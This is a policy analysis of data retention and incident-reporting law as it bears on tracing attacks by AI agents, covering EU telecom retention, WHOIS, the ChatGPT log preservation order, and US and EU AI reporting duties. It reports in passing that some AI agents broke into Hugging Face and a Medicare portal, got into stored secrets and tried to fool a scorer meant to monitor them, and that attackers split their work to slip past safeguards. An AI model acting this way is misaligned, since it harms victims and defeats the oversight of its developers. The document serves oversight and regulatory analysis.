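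The Court may soon have to decide how strict the separation must be. In September 2026 one of its advisers, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, concluded in a non-binding opinion that Belgium's retention law breaches EU law. His reason, according to Mondaq's *AG Opinion Flags New Data Retention Compliance Risks For Irish Telecoms*, was that the law lets companies keep a broad range of data without requiring them to separate the categories technically.

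Governments have applied the rules differently. France has declared a continuous threat to national security since 1994, which in practice lets it keep everyone's data. Italy can require traffic data to be kept for six years for terrorism and organised crime. Germany has had no working retention duty since 2010, and Austria, Slovenia, Romania and the Netherlands have no general one. An investigator tracing an attack through several of these countries may find full records in some and none in others.

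Police say they lose evidence because of this. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and prosecutors, warned in 2025 that companies routinely delete traffic data before a request arrives. The two agencies also want companies to keep port numbers, which help distinguish customers who share one internet address.

But nobody has shown convincingly how many crimes retention solves. In a 2020 study for the European Commission, police could not give reliable figures for the number of cases in which retained data had been decisive, although some interviews suggested an indirect benefit. A Max Planck Institute study for the German justice ministry, published in 2012, found no sign that police in Germany had solved fewer crimes after retention stopped. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights acknowledged that no empirical data supported the usefulness of tracing communications, but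 said it had no doubt that tracing was useful.

The best evidence in favour of retention is a 2026 academic study that compared 11 member states between 2000 and 2019. It found that crime fell significantly after they introduced retention, though only after a year or more. The fall appeared to come from deterrence, with people behaving differently because they felt watched, rather than from additional arrests. This supports retention as a crime policy, but only weakly supports it as a source of evidence. Feeling watched may also deter lawful conversations, such as a civil servant's call to a journalist.

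The age of the data police request is a better guide to how long a record stays useful. In figures the Commission published in 2011, about 70% of the data was no more than three months old when police first requested it, and about 90% was no more than six months old. These figures probably understate the demand for older records, because police seldom ask for data they know a company has deleted. The 2020 study found that police typically asked for data up to a year old where the law required retention, and three to six months old where it did not.

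Privacy groups prefer *quick freeze*, in which the authorities order a company to preserve particular records it already holds while they seek permission to read them. The company still deletes most people's data on its usual schedule. Poland allows a freeze of 90 days, Slovenia 30 days with one extension to 60, and Austria a year. A freeze can't bring back what a company has deleted or never recorded. The EU's e-evidence rules let authorities order a company in another member state to preserve data, but these orders can't recover missing data either.

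In July 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to propose a new EU data retention law. Bird & Bird's *Time to revisit data retention?* reports that the Commission's call for evidence drew more than 5,000 responses, many strongly opposed. Most governments wanted companies to keep data for around a year, but González Vidal and Mildebrath report that reservations from at least one influential state had made a proposal less certain. Germany's cabinet had backed its own bill, which would require internet providers to keep IP addresses for three months. TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* lists hosting and cloud storage among the services a new EU law might cover. If the law covered them, cloud operators might have to keep connection records like those that would have helped at Modal.

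### Domain registrations after 2018

Anyone who registers an internet domain gives a name, postal address, email address and telephone number to a registrar, the company that sells the domain. For years registrars published these details in a directory called WHOIS. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, let registrars hide the personal details. Registrars still had to collect this information, but investigators lost access to it.

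The change hid much more than the home addresses of private individuals in Europe. Interisle Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that the registrants of about 86% of domains couldn't be identified from the directory, up from about a quarter before the regulation. It thought registrars were hiding perhaps five times as much as the regulation required, partly because they also hid the details of companies, which the regulation doesn't protect. Registrars could reply that they often can't tell whether a customer is a person or a company, and that they risk a fine for publishing a person's details but not for withholding a company's.

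Two industry groups that fight online abuse, M3AAWG and the Anti-Phishing Working Group, surveyed investigators and security staff in 2018 and again in 2021. Almost all of the nearly 300 respondents to the later survey said that the hidden registration data made it harder to connect malicious domains to the people behind them. The respondents chose to take part and wanted the data back, so although the survey is good evidence that their work became harder, it is a weak basis for estimating how much more crime went unsolved.

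The directory often did not contain a domain owner's true name, since criminals had always been able to enter a false one. But investigators could search it for other domains with the same false name or telephone number, and one of those might contain a mistake that exposed the owner. They lost this search, and access on request does not restore it, because an investigator has to ask about a particular domain and the search was meant to find domains they did not know about.

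In November 2023, ICANN began a pilot service that passes requests for hidden registration data to registrars. Registrars choose whether to take part and decide each request themselves. According to ICANN's published figures, they granted only a minority of requests. This doesn't prove obstruction, because some requests are incomplete and others concern domains registered through a privacy service, for which the registrar has only the service's details.

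There is a strong case for hiding the registration data of private individuals. A person who set up a website about their illness or their government had to publish a home address or lie. Spammers collected the details in bulk, and stalkers could look up a particular victim. Registrants also had no way to learn who had looked up their details.

NIS2, a 2022 EU cybersecurity law, is meant to make the hidden records more useful. Registrars and the registries that run endings such as .eu must keep accurate registration data and have procedures for verifying it. They must publish the data that is not personal and reply within 72 hours to lawful, properly justified requests, though the reply may be a refusal. Member states had until October 2024 to write this into national law, and many were late. Checking that an email address works also reveals little about who owns it.

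### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging among other things that people were using ChatGPT to read its articles without paying. To test this, the newspaper and other publishers wanted to examine users' conversations. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all of them. The publishers asked again in May, and *Order* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those it would delete at a user's request or because of privacy laws.

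Three days later, in a second *Order* (Wang, 2025), she refused to reconsider. She was concerned that a user who had got round the newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and ask OpenAI to delete everything. If such users deleted more than others, a sample of the remaining conversations would understate the copying. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June and called this a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025). The reasoning applies at least as well to cyberattacks, because someone who has used a model to break into a company has a strong reason to delete the conversation.

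The order covered ChatGPT's free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and businesses that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API). According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or API customers with a contract under which OpenAI stores nothing. Ordinary users, who had no part in the lawsuit, therefore had the least protection.

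OpenAI (2025) objected that the tens of billions of conversations it already kept were enough to sample, and that the publishers had no evidence that anyone had deleted conversations to hide what they had done. API customers could not have done so, because they could not delete individual requests. OpenAI also said that full compliance would take months of engineering. Its main complaint was about trust, since people had discussed their illnesses, marriages and trade secrets on the understanding that they could erase what they wrote. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) quotes Wang as saying that the order was "not forever", and reports that she promised the data would not become public.

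OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted conversations ended on 26 September 2025, about four and a half months after it began. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving the output of accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had named, many of them little-known news sites. The agreement replaced the retention of everybody's conversations with something like the targeted retention that the EU's Court of Justice allows for fighting serious crime.

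The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then sought 120 million, and settled for the 20 million that OpenAI handed over. Anderson Kill, a law firm, says the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out deleted and temporary chats. The sample therefore included none of the chats preserved under the 2025 order.

OpenAI (2025) also opposed the handover. It told the court in December that, by the publishers' own estimate, between 0.001% and 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were specifically relevant to their claims, and it offered to search for those and hand them over. On 5 January 2026, Stein nevertheless upheld Wang's order for all 20 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied,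 with controls meant to stop the newspaper from copying or printing irrelevant data.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it added a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these conversations as "recently discovered". OpenAI found them more than two years into the lawsuit, which is a reason for caution when a developer says it has searched everything.

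Before handing over the 20 million ChatGPT logs, OpenAI removed names, contact details and identifying numbers. It pointed out that the logs still contained private information, such as a user's finances or immigration status, which might be enough for an acquaintance to recognise the user. The same procedure would remove the information most useful for attribution. The publishers only needed to know what people had asked for, but an investigator of a cyberattack needs to identify the account behind a particular conversation.

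OpenAI received the list of conversations in August 2025 and still had not finished preparing them by 10 December. The company compresses old logs and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. To find a phrase, it has to unpack every conversation that might contain it. An investigator who knows when an attack took place could narrow the search by date, but one who has only a phrase would be asking OpenAI to unpack billions of conversations.

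Although the order was not meant to help the police, OpenAI said it could use the preserved data to meet legal obligations, which include complying with a valid search warrant. A court that orders a company to keep evidence for one case therefore also preserves it for others who may try to obtain it.

### What AI developers keep

Once the order ended, OpenAI could return to its ordinary practice. Its published terms from June 2025 were as follows.

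| OpenAI service | What happens to prompts and answers |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | OpenAI keeps them until the user deletes them, then erases them within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Team | The same, with each member of the team deciding |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators set the period; OpenAI erases deleted conversations within 30 days |
| API | OpenAI removes them from its logs after 30 days |
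| API with zero data retention | OpenAI never logs them |

OpenAI keeps data longer when the law or security requires it. Under the consumer terms Anthropic revised in August 2025, Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if the user allows training on them, and otherwise for 30 days after deletion. If its systems flag a conversation for breaking its rules, it can keep the conversation for up to two years and the scores those systems assign for up to seven years.

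Flagging is a kind of targeted retention in which the developer chooses the targets. It works well for attacks that safeguards detect. However, GTG-1002 split its work into jobs that each looked legitimate, so a developer that had not recognised the pattern within 30 days might have lost its records of the early part of the campaign.

Thirty days could also have been too short for some of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare break-in, and Anthropic's review in July found intrusions dating back to April. Both companies still had the records because the agents were their own. If customers had run the agents through an API with 30-day retention, the developer could have said who held the account and how much they had used it, but not what anyone had told the agent to do.

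Under a zero data retention contract, the developer keeps no record of the instructions. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reason to want such a contract, because they have promised their clients confidentiality and a thief or an opposing lawyer might obtain any stored copy. Developers offer it because these customers might otherwise go to a competitor. The worry about stored copies has some basis, since OpenAI's own agents got into the company's stored secrets in July 2026.

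### Keep everything, keep account data, or freeze on request

The argument for keeping everything is that nobody knows in advance which conversation will matter. Doing so would have preserved the freelancer's request for the port's schedules, however late the port found the theft. But the experience with telephone data gives little reason to expect many more solved cases, and conversations with a chatbot are far more intimate. Under the 2006 directive, phone companies recorded that someone had called a doctor, whereas a developer that kept everything would have what the patient told the chatbot. Europe's judges would not accept keeping telephone data on everyone, so a law requiring developers to keep everyone's conversations would have little chance in the EU, except perhaps in response to a specific and serious threat.

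Keeping account data without content is easier to defend. A developer could delete the text after 30 days but keep the account's registration and payment details, request times and internet addresses for, say, a year. That would match what most EU governments want from telephone companies and would have covered the delay in every 2026 incident mentioned above. The times and addresses still show when someone sleeps and where they travel, so it would be sensible to require the separation that the Court demands for internet addresses, with payment details stored apart from addresses and a record kept of who combined them.

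A more serious limitation of account data is that investigators must connect the attack to an account before the data can lead them to a person. If the agent's tools ran on someone else's machine, the victim's records will contain no address that also appears in the developer's log. Investigators may then have to make the connection through text, either a planted marker or a file the agent read, and that text would have been deleted. With hashes of the deleted entries, a developer could confirm a transcript that investigators had found elsewhere, but could not recover an unknown instruction. So account data alone can rarely show whether anyone ordered the harm.

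Keeping WHOIS data did little for investigators once each request depended on a registrar's discretion and covered only one domain. Unlike those investigators, developers can search all their own accounts for shared traits, as Anthropic did with the fixed prompt it attributes to Alibaba. An outside investigator should therefore be able to ask which other accounts resemble a suspect one, as well as who holds it. It would also be worth setting a deadline for answers, like the 72 hours in NIS2.

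Freezing the records is the best way to save their content, if someone asks before they are deleted. American law already lets the authorities require communications and storage companies to preserve records for a renewable period of 90 days without a judge's approval, though it may not cover conversations with an AI model. A freeze would give Norway time to pursue its request for legal assistance.

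A telephone company can freeze a suspect's records because the police have a number. The victim of an AI agent often has no account to name, only the time of the attack and some text that the agent read or wrote. If the police asked every developer to freeze everything for that day, that would amount to general retention. Instead, a developer could search the relevant hours for the text and hold any matching session, disclosing nothing until a court approved. It would have to do this before the 30 days were up, so the victim would need to share a usable piece of text early. Hugging Face's public disclosure in July contained no such text.

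A combination of these rules would suit most customers. Developers would keep content for a month, account data for a year and flagged conversations for longer, with a quick way to halt deletion of the rest. The effect on privacy would be modest compared with that of the 2025 order, and most of this is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic already do. The combination would work less well for customers who have paid for no storage. An attacker is unlikely to get such a contract in his own name, but he can steal the key of a business that has one, leaving the developer with billing records but not the instructions he sent. Developers could require these customers to keep their own logs for a month. Confidential text would then stay with the business that owes the duty of confidence, but the logs would not record a thief who uses the key from his own computer.

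## Laws that require developers to report serious incidents

A developer can keep records of an incident without reporting it to any government. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require AI developers to report serious incidents, or soon will. None of them requires a cloud operator to report what a customer's agent did on a rented machine.

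### The duties side by side

The AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants. Article 55 covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply with Article 55. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show that it complies another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

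Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows that the three American laws share most of their wording. The American columns below follow the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

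| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 August 2026 on paper | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | The system's provider | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | As California | As California |
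| To whom | The national authority where the incident happened, or the EU's AI Office if the provider also built the model | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | The same; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Critical safety incidents" | As California | As California |
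| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Under the code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach; otherwise as for high-risk systems | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Required contents | An account of the incident, followed by an investigation of its cause | Under the code, the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the inputs used | Date, reasons it qualifies, a short statement, whether it involved internal use | As California | Date, reasons it qualifies, a short statement |
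| Confidential? | Officials must protect trade secrets | Officials must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Maximum penalty | Set by each member state | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As New York |

All three states also require a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The fines for failing to report apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million fine is small for companies of that size. OpenAI spends more than that every two days searching its own records for incidents.

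New York's shorter deadline was a late compromise. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the governor had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Legislators instead got a 72-hour deadline and a "reasonable belief" standard for reporting. The governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

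### What the states count as an incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised also counts. So does a model using deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

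A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

Because of the last condition, a developer may have to decide whether anyone was directing its model before it knows whether it must report an incident. GTG-1002's operators approved each move from scanning to attacking. If they had caused $2 billion in damage, Anthropic could have argued that the cyberattack clause did not apply because people were supervising. A government that suspects a rival state of using an American model would then receive no report under these laws, unless the model had also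 evaded someone's control or helped with a weapon.

The amount of harm required is also unclear. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" most naturally means that the 50 casualties or the $1 billion in damage have already occurred. A regulator might argue that a smaller harm from the same kind of event is enough, but the bill's history weighs against this reading. A California State Assembly analysis records that late amendments limited some categories to actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

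### Models used only inside the company

The American laws clearly cover models that a developer has not released. They apply to anyone who has trained, or started training, a sufficiently large model, and the reporting forms must have a place to say whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

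It is unclear whether the laws cover some models. A model halfway through training may not yet have passed 10²⁶ operations. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it might not cover a research model that never leaves a company's servers in Texas.

The EU's position is much less clear. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. It excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. A recital, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, also suggests that a purely internal model is exempt if it isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights.

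Since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, the Act may cover only the small part of the attack that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Office could argue that the Act covers the rest too, either because a test that breaks into another company affects people's rights or because the unreleased model was a further version of one already on the market. No court has decided either point.

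### The European duty to keep logs

A report is more useful if the records behind it still exist. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. By comparison, OpenAI normally keeps requests from its API customers for about a month.

Pustozerova and colleagues criticize the Act for not specifying what to record about an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory or the tasks it hands to other agents. They add that six months may be too short a time to keep records if an attacker compromises an agent gradually, for example by planting one harmless-looking note at a time in its memory.

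The duty does not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the logging rules would have started to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists systems for employment, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure in this group. The deadline for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

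The duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the EU AI Act kept its original start date of 2 August 2026. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the first of these contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. The duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems therefore starts before the rules that define them, so it probably has no effect until December 2027.

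Even if the logging rules had been in force, they would not have helped in the two incidents tested below, because an agent that practises hacking or looks up medical spending is not doing a job on the high-risk list.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents under each law

When these incidents came to light, only California's law and the EU's duty for general-purpose models were in force. The dates in the table show when OpenAI would have had to report if each law had applied and the incident had qualified. The deadlines run from 20 July, when OpenAI matched its records with Hugging Face's, and from 12 August, by which time its security team had a written record of the Medicare break-in.

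| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| California | Arguably due, by 4 August | Almost certainly not due; otherwise by 27 August |
| New York and Illinois, had they applied | Arguably due, by 23 July | Almost certainly not due; otherwise by 15 August |
| EU code of practice | Probably due for GPT-5.6 Sol, by 25 July; unclear for the research model | Unclear, by 17 August |
| EU Article 73 | Not due | Not due |
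| What OpenAI did | Announced it publicly on 21 July | Emailed Services Australia on 10 September |

Nobody died at Hugging Face and the damage was far below $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report the incident in California only if its agents had deceived it. Their transcripts show that they tried. But the scorer they mainly tried to fool was not running, so a lawyer could argue that they had not subverted any real monitoring. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably does not apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking rather than honesty. The behaviour must also have shown a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did.

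The starting date is also open to argument. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours run from when a developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if its staff don't draw that conclusion. OpenAI's responders found on 5 July that agents had taken over the Artifactory server. If the takeover met the definition, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before agents first got data out of Hugging Face. But staff who thought the test could continue would not have filed a report, so the rule would mainly have given a regulator grounds to penalise OpenAI afterwards.

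In the Medicare case, the published accounts give no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. It attacked somebody else's website, which the American definitions cover only if the result is a catastrophe. The code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, since the agent ran its own instructions on a government server, but the data was limited and the code does not specify how serious a breach must be. It is also unclear whether the AI Office expects reports of incidents entirely outside Europe.

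A report in either case might not have reached the country concerned. California may pass reports to its own officials and the federal government, but neither its law nor Illinois's mentions foreign governments. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include Australia's. Under any of these laws, Services Australia would probably still have depended on OpenAI's email.

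A Californian report would not necessarily have shown the government whether anyone had directed the model, because the form has no question about who gave the instructions. If the developer answered that the incident involved internal use, that would rule out a customer but not an employee or an intruder. The developer would also have to explain why the incident qualified, and if the reason was deception, the explanation would at least imply that the model had acted against the company's wishes.

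The EU's code comes closest to addressing whether someone directed the agent. The final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must describe the inputs that contributed to the model's harmful outputs, which should include the agent's instructions. Developers must also keep their documentation of an incident for five years. But the report only has to describe the evidence, so the AI Office would have to request the transcripts separately.

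### How regulators have used their powers

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers. It reportedly began sending information requests that month. These requests could be more useful than incident reports for attribution, because officials can ask who instructed an agent and which records support the answer.

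California's incident reports are closed to the public, so outsiders can't look up whether OpenAI filed one about Hugging Face. Even the legislators who receive the reports may get versions with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). California's first annual summary, with anonymised totals, is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first summary is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that. Because there are so few developers, anonymous totals may reveal little, or may make it easy to guess which company had the incident.

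The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences the reports will have. California's most visible action so far, its lawsuit against OpenAI, followed a subpoena. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, which doesn't match SB 53's penalty, so that claim apparently rests on older law.

From 2028, Illinois, unlike the other states, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor may see unredacted versions of the documents the developers publish. The audit covers whether a company follows its own safety framework, including its procedures for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. It does not clearly cover the accuracy of individual incident reports.

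### What encourages candour in aviation and cybersecurity

American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. This gives a pilot who has strayed into the wrong airspace a good reason to describe exactly what happened.

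That system is voluntary, but Pustozerova and colleagues point to a 2014 EU aviation regulation that combines compulsory reporting with similar protection. Under its "just culture" principle, the authorities do not punish people for honest mistakes but can still punish gross negligence and deliberate violations. The paper suggests a similar approach for reports under Article 73.

Legal protection for those who report incidents would be easier to justify for an individual engineer than for an AI company. A pilot who reports a mistake usually has little to gain from hiding how the airline trained him, whereas a developer that reports an attack by its own model would be asking for leniency over its choices about tests and safeguards. A sensible rule could protect staff who report and bar officials from penalising a company merely for reporting, while leaving the victim free to sue.

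Cybersecurity law also offers a better model for incident reports. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, cloud operators and many other companies must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and usually a final report within a month. The early warning must state, where applicable, whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. The final report must give the likely root cause. Under the directive, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase a company's liability. A 2022 US law on attacks against critical infrastructure similarly limits regulators' use of a company's report to punish it.

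Reporting rules also affect public beliefs about how often incidents happen. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA warns against using its voluntary reports to estimate how often problems occur, and that a database of data breaches carries a warning that legal requirements skew its sources. State figures on AI incidents will have the same bias. They would include a model that deceived its developer, but might leave out a hundred break-ins like the one in Australia.

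### Would developers write defensively?

Critics can argue that compulsory reports are worse evidence than voluntary ones. A company reporting to Illinois will know that the Attorney General, who receives the report, also sues for penalties. Its lawyers will therefore avoid phrases such as "loss of control" and give only the "short and plain statement" that the law requires. OpenAI's full report on Hugging Face contained far more than any of the American forms would have, including unflattering details about ignored warnings. A company that had already filed a cautious version with the state might have been reluctant to publish a franker one that contradicted it.

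A short deadline could make a developer's first report less reliable. Within 72 hours a developer may not know whether a customer, a thief or its own agent was responsible, and a company that guesses may later feel bound to defend the guess. The RAISE Act also expressly allows a large developer to argue that someone else was to blame. That is fair, since it may be true, but the developer's lawyers would have good reason to avoid ruling out that argument in the first report.

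The best argument for requiring reports is that developers often stay silent otherwise. Google and Meta acknowledged their models' intrusions only after journalists found out, and OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about a break-in that it had already recorded. The government learns from even a defensive report that an incident happened, when it happened and which company to question. The report also commits the developer to an account that investigators can compare with the victim's logs. If the developer later blames a foreign state, the report will help show whether it believed that at the time.

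The three states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The ban should discourage lies, but it may not cover a false account of an ordinary intrusion that nobody believes could have caused 50 deaths.

The duty seems worth having on balance, though the American forms need changing. They could let a developer choose between "directed", "not directed" and "not yet known", state its confidence, and list the records it has preserved. Fixed answers would leave less room for evasive wording, and Pustozerova and colleagues recommend broad categories over narrative text for privacy reasons. They also warn that an attacker could provoke an incident to force a company's secrets into a report, which is a reason to keep the transcripts themselves out of the first filing.

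The three states should also require developers to correct their reports. Under their current laws, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it. A company that had blamed its own agent, and then discovered that an outsider had stolen a key and given the agent the order, would not have to tell the state. Under the EU's code, the company would have to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident.
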